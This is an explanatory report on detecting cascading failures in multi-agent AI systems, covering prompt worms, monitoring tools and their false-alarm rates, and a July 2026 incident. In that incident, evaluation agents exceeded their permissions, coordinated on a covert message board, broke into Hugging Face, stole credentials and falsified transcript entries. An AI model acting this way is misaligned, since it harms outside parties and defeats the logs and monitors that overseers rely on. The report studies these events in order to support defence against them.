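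Changing the arrangement still helped more than changing the model. In matched runs, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. All three models were fairly small or fast, so the comparison doesn't show what a much stronger model would do.

Zhou and colleagues also found that 20.7% of failures with complete detection records were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign. The share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived in valid form with some of its content missing, and fell to zero when the final evidence was late or never came. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The final answer happened to match the expected one, but the run still counted as a failure because of the missing evidence. The study therefore counts some runs as failures that a user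 would not.

Retries consistently caused agents to receive duplicate requests, but packets duplicated by the network did not. A second copy of "Pay invoice 4471" could make a payment agent pay twice, so the bank connection should refuse an invoice number it has already processed.

More connections between agents aren't always safer, because they can carry errors as well as corrections. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a network of a given size can be reliable in normal use and still keep errors below the point where they spread. The flat arrangement avoids much of this problem by adding a single link for evidence instead of letting every agent read everything.

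### Prompts that copy themselves

An ordinary false claim spreads only if agents find a reason to repeat it, but a self-propagating prompt also includes an instruction to pass it on, which can keep p high at every step. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), earlier research showed that such prompts could spread through AI applications and directly between agents, but relied on hand-built attacks that didn't last beyond one session. The paper's experiments concern prompts that persist in files agents later reread, and that can move between agent frameworks.

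If a prompt is stored in a file, deleting the original message won't stop it. The SOC also has to find and clean every store the affected agents wrote to before it restarts the agents, or they may read the prompt again.

The success rates from these studies are a poor guide to real networks. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested five models in an isolated setting and predicts slower spread in real networks, with less success at each step, because other messages compete for an agent's attention, platforms filter or shorten text, and some operators restrict what agents may write or run. The result still shows that current agents can pass such prompts on, which is reason enough to log what agents write to shared files.

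### From four agents to a thousand

Most of these teams have only a few agents. Even *Corrupting Ties* (2026), which compares five ways of connecting agents, uses five agents in each, all on the same model. If an error infects 100% of a four-agent team, it has spread from one agent to only three others. These experiments don't measure whether an error spreads beyond the team, which is mainly what a company with 1,000 agents needs to know.

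Rare failures are also easy to miss in small samples. In several combinations of framework and task, Xie and colleagues saw no corrupted results in 60 runs with the plain false claim. Even if all 60 runs were independent, the true rate could still be almost 5%, which could mean nearly 50 corrupted payments a day at 1,000 invoices a day. But the runs were three repeats of 20 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate tasks would.

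A large deployment could be safer or more dangerous than a laboratory experiment. Most of its agents never read each other's output, and ordinary software with fixed rules often stands between them. But laboratory teams work on one task for a few rounds and then stop, while a false entry in a supplier register can mislead new readers for months. Many agents may also depend on the same model, so one misleading document could fool them all.

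The mechanisms should therefore transfer better than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect that a compromised hub will do more damage than a compromised worker, that a separate source of evidence will help, and that an error will be harder to remove once other work depends on it. But the infection rate from a four-agent test is not suitable for a risk assessment of a whole company.

A company can get better estimates by testing its own system. It could put a test invoice with a known false account number into a copy of the system that has no connection to the bank, and use the traces to count the agents that received the number and those that adopted it, and to find where a check stopped it. That would give rough values for k, p and c, and show whether the number reached the register. The company would have to repeat the test regularly, because a new model version can change how the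 agents behave together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting any agent that has received a software update.

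## How well detectors perform in tests

A company can plant an account number to test how far an error could spread, but it needs a detector to catch real errors. Most detectors that researchers and vendors have proposed for agent traffic belong to one of five families.

| Family | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Call records with caller, callee, time and trace ID | Counts calls and compares the counts with limits that a person chose | An alert that names the rule and the calls |
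| Behavioural baselines | An agent's steps, including text, tools, timing and errors | Measures how far the steps depart from a statistical description of normal ones | A score for each step |
| Graph methods | Messages, with sender and receiver | Compares each agent with the others in the network | A score for each agent |
| Causal-influence methods | The activity of all agents over several turns | Estimates how much each agent's activity explains what the others do next | An alarm for the whole team, with suspects |
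| AI judges | A transcript, or part of one | Has a language model read it and look for problems | A verdict, often with reasons |

A detector's detection rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags. Most detectors give each run a score and flag the runs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Studies often also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

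### Rules for visible symptoms

OWASP's symptoms of a cascading failure are a good starting point for rules because a SOC can count most of them. SC Media's summary of the symptoms includes fan-out, where errors and malicious actions spread across connected agents and workflows, as well as spread from one customer to another and feedback loops that can trigger repeated unsafe actions. The OWASP text quoted in Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI* also refers to "measurable fan-out". The limits in the rules below are invented, and each company would have to find its own.

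| Symptom | Possible rule | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | One agent calls more than 20 others within a minute | A month-end batch of invoices |
| Loop | Two agents exchange more than 10 calls in one trace | The check agent keeps asking for missing details |
| Repeated intent | An agent requests the same action more than 5 times in an hour | Retries after a short outage |
| New caller-callee pair | An agent calls one it hasn't called in 90 days | An unusual invoice, or a new agent |
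| Spread between customers | A task for one customer reads data written during another's | A shared template |
| Missing signal | No supplier checks for an hour of the working day | A public holiday |

An agent can phrase the same request in many ways, so the rule for counting repeated intents should compare structured fields such as the invoice number, the amount and the account.

Rules work best on failures that cause a lot of traffic. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that serve AI models, rates as "loud" a retry storm in which a model provider has a brief outage and all the agents that depend on it retry at the same fixed interval. The catalogue's test simulates 100 agents switching at once to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each agent retried every second, the provider would receive 6,000 requests a minute, 400 times its limit, which a SOC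 could detect with a simple rule.

A failure can be worse when it reduces the number of alerts. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, describes a hypothetical planning agent that misreads server use because of a mix-up in units. Other agents then shut down capacity that the company needs. The number of alerts falls because the overloaded parts of the system can no longer send any, and a monitoring agent reports the drop as a success. Snyk therefore recommends alerting when expected signals stop, a simple check that teams can easily forget.

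None of the rules in the table would catch the false invoice. Each pair of agents had worked together before, no agent repeated a request, and the number of calls was normal. A rule that compared the account on the invoice with the supplier's last one would catch it, but someone would have to think of that rule in advance. Before switching any rule on, a SOC can run it over a month of old records and count the alerts.

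### How CASPIAN measures influence

Causal-influence methods are meant to detect cascades in which no single message looks wrong. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector and tests it against several others. The detector monitors four channels: messages between agents, shared memory, tool calls, and "execution", which covers run-time data such as response times, token counts and errors. After each turn, it estimates how much each agent influenced every other through each channel.

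1. CASPIAN converts each event into a short list of numbers. For text, these numbers represent the meaning. For run-time data, they are the measurements themselves.
2. It keeps a running average of each agent's past behaviour in each channel, with more weight on recent turns.
3. It uses this average to predict what the agent will do now, and subtracts the prediction from what the agent actually does.
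4. It measures how strongly the remainder depends on what another agent has just done.

In symbols, the influence of agent i on agent j through one channel is

a<sub>ij</sub>(t) = I(u<sub>i</sub>(t); v<sub>j</sub>(t) | h<sub>j</sub>(t−1))

u<sub>i</sub>(t) and v<sub>j</sub>(t) are what agents i and j do at turn t, and h<sub>j</sub>(t−1) is agent j's history up to the previous turn. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing u helps predict v beyond what h already predicts. Another approval from a check agent that approves almost everything is not evidence of influence, but the score rises if that agent suddenly starts writing about changed bank details just after the retrieval agent mentions them.

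Venkatesh and colleagues call this causal influence but define it as prediction. CASPIAN doesn't change one agent's behaviour to see whether another reacts. If two agents read the same poisoned document and one responds a turn earlier, CASPIAN could report that the faster agent influenced the slower one.

### When CASPIAN raises an alarm

CASPIAN combines the four channels into one table, with a row and a column for each agent, and rescales it so that busy agents don't dominate. It then computes the table's two largest singular values, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>. These measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence flows through the team. In normal work one pattern usually dominates, for example an orchestrator directing its workers. In a cascade, according to Venkatesh and colleagues, the patterns become more equal and reinforce each other, so the gap between them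 narrows:

g = 1 − λ<sub>2</sub>/λ<sub>1</sub>

If λ<sub>1</sub> is 1 and λ<sub>2</sub> rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.5.

CASPIAN enters a watch state when total influence grows, the gap (g) narrows and λ<sub>1</sub> rises. It raises an alarm immediately if there is a path of strong links through the team and either the ratio of the two values has changed abruptly or the influence has spread over several channels. Otherwise, it waits for 1/g turns, rounded up and including the current one, so a gap of 0.5 means a window of two turns and a gap of 0.2 means five. It then raises the alarm if the watch conditions held for at least half of the window and there was at least one abrupt change or spread across channels. Oddly, this makes confirmation slowest when the gap is smallest, which is when a cascade should be most advanced.

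The formulas in the paper don't quite match this description. To rescale the table, CASPIAN divides each entry by the square root of the sender's outgoing influence times the receiver's incoming influence. If these are the row and column totals, as one would expect, the largest singular value of the rescaled table is always 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so λ<sub>1</sub> can hardly rise. The test for an abrupt change also passes whenever the gap has narrowed, so it filters nothing out. The test results come from the researchers' software, which may calculate these quantities differently. A company that wants to try CASPIAN should therefore start from their code instead of rebuilding the method from the paper.

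### The same attacks, several detectors

Venkatesh and colleagues took 558 attacks and 169 harmless tasks from two collections, TAMAS and ACIArena. The attacks manipulate messages, corrupt tools or memory, or turn several agents against the task. The researchers ran every scenario on AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate, for a total of 2,908 runs. In the main tests, the agents used GPT-5.4.

They compared CASPIAN with other detectors on two of the four frameworks. The table shows a selection of the results for AutoGen.

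| Detector | Family | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Attacks flagged within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter for single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Judge that reads one turn | AI judge | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Judge that reads ten turns | AI judge | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Judge that reads the whole run | AI judge | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| G-Safeguard | Graph | 61.6% | 48.2% |
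| BlindGuard | Graph | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | Causal influence | 86.8% | 79.2% |

The judges perform better when they are given more of the run, which makes sense if the evidence for a cascade is spread over many messages. But a judge that is given the whole run can't produce a result until the agents have finished.

The graph detectors look for agents that stand out from their neighbours. They treat the team as a network, with agents as points and messages as links. They represent each agent by combining the content of its messages with its position in the network, and give a high score to agents whose representation is unusual. BlindGuard, which is meant for attacks that are new to the detector, detected attacks best of the three graph detectors tested. It flagged about half of them within five turns, without using an AI model to read the conversation.

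CASPIAN's large lead over the graph detectors probably comes partly from having more data, since the graph detectors mostly work on messages alone. When Venkatesh and colleagues restricted CASPIAN to messages, its detection rate across all four frameworks fell from 79.0% to 61.2%, close to BlindGuard's. With messages, memory and tools, it reached 75.3%. For a SOC, this suggests that recording memory and tool use may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. The method still matters, because replacing the influence estimate with a simple similarity measure cut the detection rate to 53.4%, even with all four channels.

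The paper's detection rates for CASPIAN on the LLM Debate framework are hard to reconcile. The comparison lists 84.2%, but none of the six separate results is above 76.1%. The AutoGen figures and the overall rate of 79.0% are safer to use.

The two columns of percentages also measure different things. The detection rate is based on the highest score that each run reached at any point, with the threshold set afterwards so that 5% of harmless runs would exceed it. The early-detection figures come from CASPIAN's live alarm, for which the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The 5% rate therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the figure of 79.2% of attacks caught within five turns.

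Even five turns may be too many. In successful attacks, a turn took about 19 seconds on TAMAS and 30 seconds on ACIArena, so five turns last between one and a half and two and a half minutes. The false invoice got from the retrieval agent to the bank in four calls and just over a minute. CASPIAN's own calculations caused little of the delay, adding less than 1% to the length of a turn.

The detection rate can also change with the model the agents run on. When the AutoGen agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview instead of GPT-5.4, the share of attacks flagged within five turns fell from 79.2% to 68.3%. With three small open models, it rose slightly.

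### A baseline from healthy runs

A behavioural baseline depends entirely on examples of normal behaviour from the company's own agents, which CASPIAN doesn't need. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests baselines that learn only from healthy runs and score an agent's steps as they happen. The study covers 2,823 runs on several models and frameworks. It provides little evidence on how failures spread to other agents because it concerns failures within an agent's run, but a SOC could put such a monitor on each important agent.

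The main monitor uses an echo-state network, a small neural network with fixed random connections. Only its last layer learns, which makes training very fast. The network predicts the agent's next step from the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and data on actions such as tool calls and response times. The monitor then adds up the prediction errors:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − κ)

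Here z<sub>t</sub> is how surprising the current step is compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 2. A single step with a surprise of 0.9 adds only 0.4 to the sum, which is well below the threshold. If every step is that surprising, the sum passes 2 at the sixth step. The method can therefore detect slow drift in which no single step is alarming, but it needs several steps to do so.

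Dubey injected several kinds of failure into live runs and reports how often the monitor caught them in up to nine datasets.

| Failure | Detection rate across datasets |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Drifting away from the goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a tool | 0–20% |

The monitor detects strange agent behavior well but often misses false information that the agent has received. It did worst on wrong documents, a category that includes the false invoice. An extra set of measurements, including comparisons of tool results with the agent's query, raised the overall detection rate for corrupted content from 28% to 59%, but it had no effect where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged.

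Baselines also transfer badly between models. Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents running Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to agents doing the same task on Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A SOC that uses baselines will probably have to rebuild them whenever an agent's model changes, and it needs runs it knows to be healthy to do so.

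Another of Dubey's results shows that a monitor with a good AUROC may not raise useful alarms. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a false-alarm budget of 5%. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake, before the evidence could build up. Many agent-to-agent tasks are about that short.

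### Checks that recompute the answer

Dubey got better results from checks that involve no statistics. One recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. Recalculating the total caught 60%, and adding the check for missing calls raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On 120 later runs, the two checks together caught 93%, again without a false alarm.

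These checks depend on knowing what a correct answer must contain, and in the test tasks a program could recompute the totals. In the invoice case, a program could compare the account in the payment instruction with the one the retrieval agent returned, but the two would match because the error came earlier. The check for missing calls is more promising, because if the company required the check agent to look up the supplier's previous account, the trace would show at once that it hadn't. A third check, which tests whether a tool's result has the right format, would accept any account number with the right number of digits.

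An AI judge can catch some of what these methods miss. In Dubey's test on 161 prompts, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 54.8% of the failures and flagged 5.2% of the healthy cases. Dubey's cost analysis had originally assumed 90% and 2%. The judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases on the same dataset. Running both makes sense if they fail on different cases. A stronger model might do better than this judge, but the SOC would still have to protect it from instructions hidden in the transcripts.

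### Which agent, and which step

An alarm alerts the SOC to a problem somewhere in the team of agents. Finding the agent and the step that caused the problem is a separate task, called attribution, and a detector can be good at one task and poor at the other.

CASPIAN identifies three agents after an alarm. The origin has the most outgoing influence at the start of the cascade. Over the period before the alarm, the amplifier has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence, and the bridge has the highest product of the two. The invented values below show how this could work for the invoice team in a single turn.

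| Agent | Outgoing | Incoming | Ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | 0.9 | 0.3 | **3.0** | 0.27 |
| Orchestrator | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.72** |
| Check agent | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Payment agent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

CASPIAN would correctly name the retrieval agent as the origin and the orchestrator as the bridge. It would also name the retrieval agent as the amplifier, because an agent that receives little from others easily gets a high ratio. If the orchestrator's outgoing influence had been slightly higher, above 0.9, CASPIAN would have named it as the origin instead. CASPIAN is therefore likely to name busy orchestrators as the origin even when they only pass on what they receive. The rescaling should reduce this effect, but an analyst should still check what the named agent received.

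In the tests, CASPIAN named the origin correctly in 72.8% to 86.0% of successful attacks, depending on the framework and the collection. It named the amplifier correctly in 68.9% to 80.7% and the bridge in 65.0% to 73.4%, but all three in only 32.6% to 50.9%. On average, it confirmed the cascade and named the agents 1.5 to 2.7 turns after the cascade started. Venkatesh and colleagues report no attribution results for MetaGPT, the framework on which early detection was weakest.

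Finding the step is much harder than finding the agent. Dubey cites earlier research on completed runs in which automatic attribution identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. These results aren't directly comparable with CASPIAN's, since they concern failed tasks in general, while the attacks in CASPIAN's tests had a clear point of entry. CASPIAN also identifies agents and paths, not the message that contained the error.

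Simple checks have the advantage that a failure points to a particular place in the trace. Dubey's check on the form of tool results caught 46% of the injected corruption, and 215 of the 218 detections came within one step of the bad data arriving. When the SOC already knows which value is false, it can trace that value back without an attribution tool. Automatic attribution is most useful when the outcome is bad and nobody yet knows which information was false.

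### Agents that stay within their permissions

A rogue agent may not cause a cascade or break any rules. To find such an agent, a SOC can compare its stated intention, permissions and observed actions, but the log has to contain all three. In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues treat reasoning, permissions, and inputs with their results as separate kinds of information that a logging system may or may not record. They rightly don't accept an agent's identity as a substitute for its permissions, because permissions can change while the agent's name stays the same.

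| Stated intention | Granted scope | Observed action | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the supplier on invoice 4471 | Read the supplier register | Tries to change an account in the register | The action is outside the scope, and access control should block it |
| Check the supplier on invoice 4471 | Read and change the register | Changes another supplier's account | The action is within the scope but doesn't fit the intention |
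| Copy every supplier's account to a file | Read the register | None yet | The intention doesn't fit the task, so there may be time to step in |
| Extract the account from invoice 4471 | Read invoices | Reads the invoice and returns 7731 | All three agree |

The last row could describe an honest agent, an agent that misread a scan, or a compromised agent that replaces the account on every large invoice. A permission system can't distinguish between them, because each is taking a kind of action the company allowed. The stated intention may not help either, since the agent writes it, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues include concealment among the behaviours some agents have begun to show.

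Dubey's results on ATBench, a collection of runs labelled safe or unsafe, also show that monitors recognise unusual actions much more easily than false statements made in the course of normal work. The monitor caught 50.8% of the cases in which an agent used excessive privileges but only 3.8% of those involving inaccurate information.

Looking at many actions together can help. Suppose that one invoice in 100 normally contains a new bank account, and that the retrieval agent has reported new accounts on 6 of the last 50 large invoices. Each report is plausible on its own. If the changes are independent, the chance of six or more is only about 1 in 90,000, so someone should telephone the suppliers. But several payments may have gone out before the pattern becomes clear. An agent with information about what a monitor flags may also change its behaviour to avoid detection.

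A group of agents can fail in the same way. In Snyk's hypothetical case, every agent did its assigned job within its permissions, but the system still failed. Snyk suggests a separate service that compares different agents' claims, for example by checking the planning agent's figure for server use against recent traffic measurements. For invoices, such a service could compare the retrieval agent's account numbers with the bank's payment history, without having to determine whether the agent was honest.

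### Ten bad calls in a million

Even an excellent detector can bury a SOC in false alerts when bad calls are rare. Suppose that agents make a million calls a day and 10 of them are bad. A detector catches 95% of bad calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, which is far better than most of the results above. It produces 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alerts and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alert is true is

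9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

An analyst would have to check about 106 alerts to find one bad call. At five minutes each, the day's alerts would take 84 hours, or a full working day for more than ten analysts. In practice, people start closing alerts without reading them properly, including the 9.5 true ones.

Improving the detection rate barely helps. A detector that caught every bad call would add about one true alert every two days and raise just as many false ones as before. To make half of the alerts true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 good calls.

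The published tests are too small to show whether any detector can do that. Venkatesh and colleagues used 676 harmless runs, so even a detector that raised no false alarms could have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. For the checks with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, the true rate could be almost 5%. Dubey's check on the form of tool results has the best evidence, with no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, but its true rate could still be up to about 0.16%. These are rates per run, and a run contains many calls.

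Suppose the million calls belong to 50,000 traces of 20 calls each. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, the level used to compare CASPIAN with other detectors, a detector would wrongly flag 2,500 traces a day. At the 17% that Dubey measured for the behavioural monitor, it would wrongly flag 8,500.

Grouping alerts by trace can reduce the load, because an analyst can examine all the alerts from one task together. How much it helps depends on how the alerts are distributed across traces. The table shows this for the detector with 0.1% false alarms per call, assuming that the ten bad calls belong to two traces with five each. It compares false alerts that occur independently with false alerts that come in clusters of ten, for example because one unusual invoice makes every step look strange.

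| What the analyst sees | False cases if scattered | False cases if clustered | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert separately | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 alerts |
| One case per trace | About 990 | 100 | 2 traces |
| Only traces with at least two alerts | About 9 | 100 | 2 traces |

If false alerts are scattered, grouping alerts by trace barely reduces the number of cases, since hardly any two fall in the same trace. Requiring two alerts in a trace then leaves about 11 cases a day, of which two are real. If false alerts come in clusters, grouping removes 90% of the cases, but a second alert adds no information because the same oddity caused both. In practice, false alerts probably fall between these extremes, so a SOC should check how its own false alerts cluster before choosing a rule.

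Requiring two alerts is also risky. If each of the ten bad calls were in a different trace, the rule would miss nearly all of them. A single false account number could easily cause only one alert. One alert should be enough to open a case for payments and changes to the supplier register, while the two-alert rule can apply to routine lookups.

Grouping by trace also fails when a problem spans several tasks. Twenty invoices with the same false account would produce twenty traces, as would twenty agents that read the same false register entry. The SOC should therefore also group alerts by shared data. If one case collected every alert involving account 7731, an analyst could read it in a few minutes and see immediately that several suppliers had apparently moved to the same bank account.

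## What incidents and surveys show

Detector tests leave out the people who have to act on the alerts. The fullest account of how people responded concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

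### A message board nobody planned

To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. It meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet, but all of them could install software from a shared package server, and some began leaving messages for each other there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

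The incident shows that behaviour can spread among far more agents than the teams of four or five used in most experiments. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, about 20% of the agents on the board were already working on that target, and within hours more than 90% were.

Those percentages apply only to agents that had found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents found it. These agents weren't a random sample, because many had a task that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that set. Agents also joined more often when OpenAI let them work longer. An agent that keeps working on a blocked task therefore seems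 worth watching, even before it does anything forbidden.

### Four chances to notice

OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something wrong on at least four dates.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
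| 5 July | After the package server failed under the agents' activity, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to identity services | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The tool raised an alert on 27 June, the day after agents had first gained administrator access, and the responders correctly identified the source. On a benchmark, that would count as an early detection. But OpenAI writes that when the package server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They dealt with a security hole in one server, and the day after evaluations resumed, agents set up a new board on the rebuilt server.

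Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The dates support Axios' harsher reading, at least for 27 June, when the responders had the right explanation but let the evaluation run.

A simple check of what the package server was storing might also have helped. The part of the server that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these belonged to the agents' messages, and fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use in a first inspection. Someone who compared these contents with what a package server normally stores would have seen that something was badly wrong, without reading any messages.

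The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two, and it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in early August. Each company had half of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing what they had found.

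By then, 69 days had passed since the first known message between the agents, 23 since the alert about the network scan, and nine since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, between the alert at 12:03 and OpenAI's first steps to stop the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by about 13:03, before the agents stole the secrets, which OpenAI's timeline lists at 14:43.

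OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### What Hugging Face could see

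Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorted through its security telemetry, and correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that some signals had reached responders late. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers.

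The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of the days people would have needed. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own computers. A SOC that plans to investigate with AI should test its chosen model on attack data in advance.

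skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a later report in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. More than a quarter of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the first known data extraction, so the total isn't a count of intrusive actions on Hugging Face's servers.

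On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had driven the attack. It accurately described an "autonomous agent framework" working through many short-lived sandboxes, but it could not have known that about 700 agents had coordinated on a message board at OpenAI. Hugging Face had records of the agents' actions, while the messages and the reasoning behind them were at OpenAI. Companies whose agents work with another firm's agents could also find that each holds only part of the record after an incident, which is another reason to agree on access beforehand.

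### What the investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues worked mostly from a copy of the main message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could identify the agent that started the board, follow a discovery from one agent to the next, and see why agents joined the attack.

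They also checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A SOC could copy this check by picking 100 calls from its gateway log each month and counting how many appear in the agents' traces.

The remaining gaps were serious enough to limit what the researchers could conclude:

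- The transcripts had start and end times but none for single actions. The researchers estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Some agents exchanged information in other places, including outside services, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
- OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator rights on its server. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but couldn't rule it out.
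- Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The researchers don't know why.

At least 96 transcripts also contained false entries. Agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but their automated search missed some false entries, including some by the agent that had started the board.

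OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding of altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two statements could both be true if the monitors read a different log, but neither report explains the difference. Either way, the altered results support the advice to keep a second record that the agent can't reach.

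The two reports also differ on what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. The second explanation seems more convincing because it rests on a detailed reading of the messages. Still, the disagreement shows that an organisation can have the agents' full reasoning and remain unsure what they were trying to do.

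To review this material, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, the researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they found no specific case of this. Few companies could afford an investigation on this scale, and the researchers were still less confident in their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident.

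OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began earlier, on 26 June, but nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's response was outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the missed warnings in May, June and early July. The account is more credible because it is unflattering to the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the list of warnings is complete.

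### How far this applies to an ordinary company

Unlike the agents in OpenAI's evaluation, agents in an invoice department don't have the job of breaking into software, and few of their tasks are impossible. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The figure is self-reported and covers one evaluation, but a reduction is believable.

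Other features apply more readily to ordinary companies, which also give many agents access to a shared store, issue one credential to many programs, and have on-call staff who must decide at night whether to stop something expensive. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

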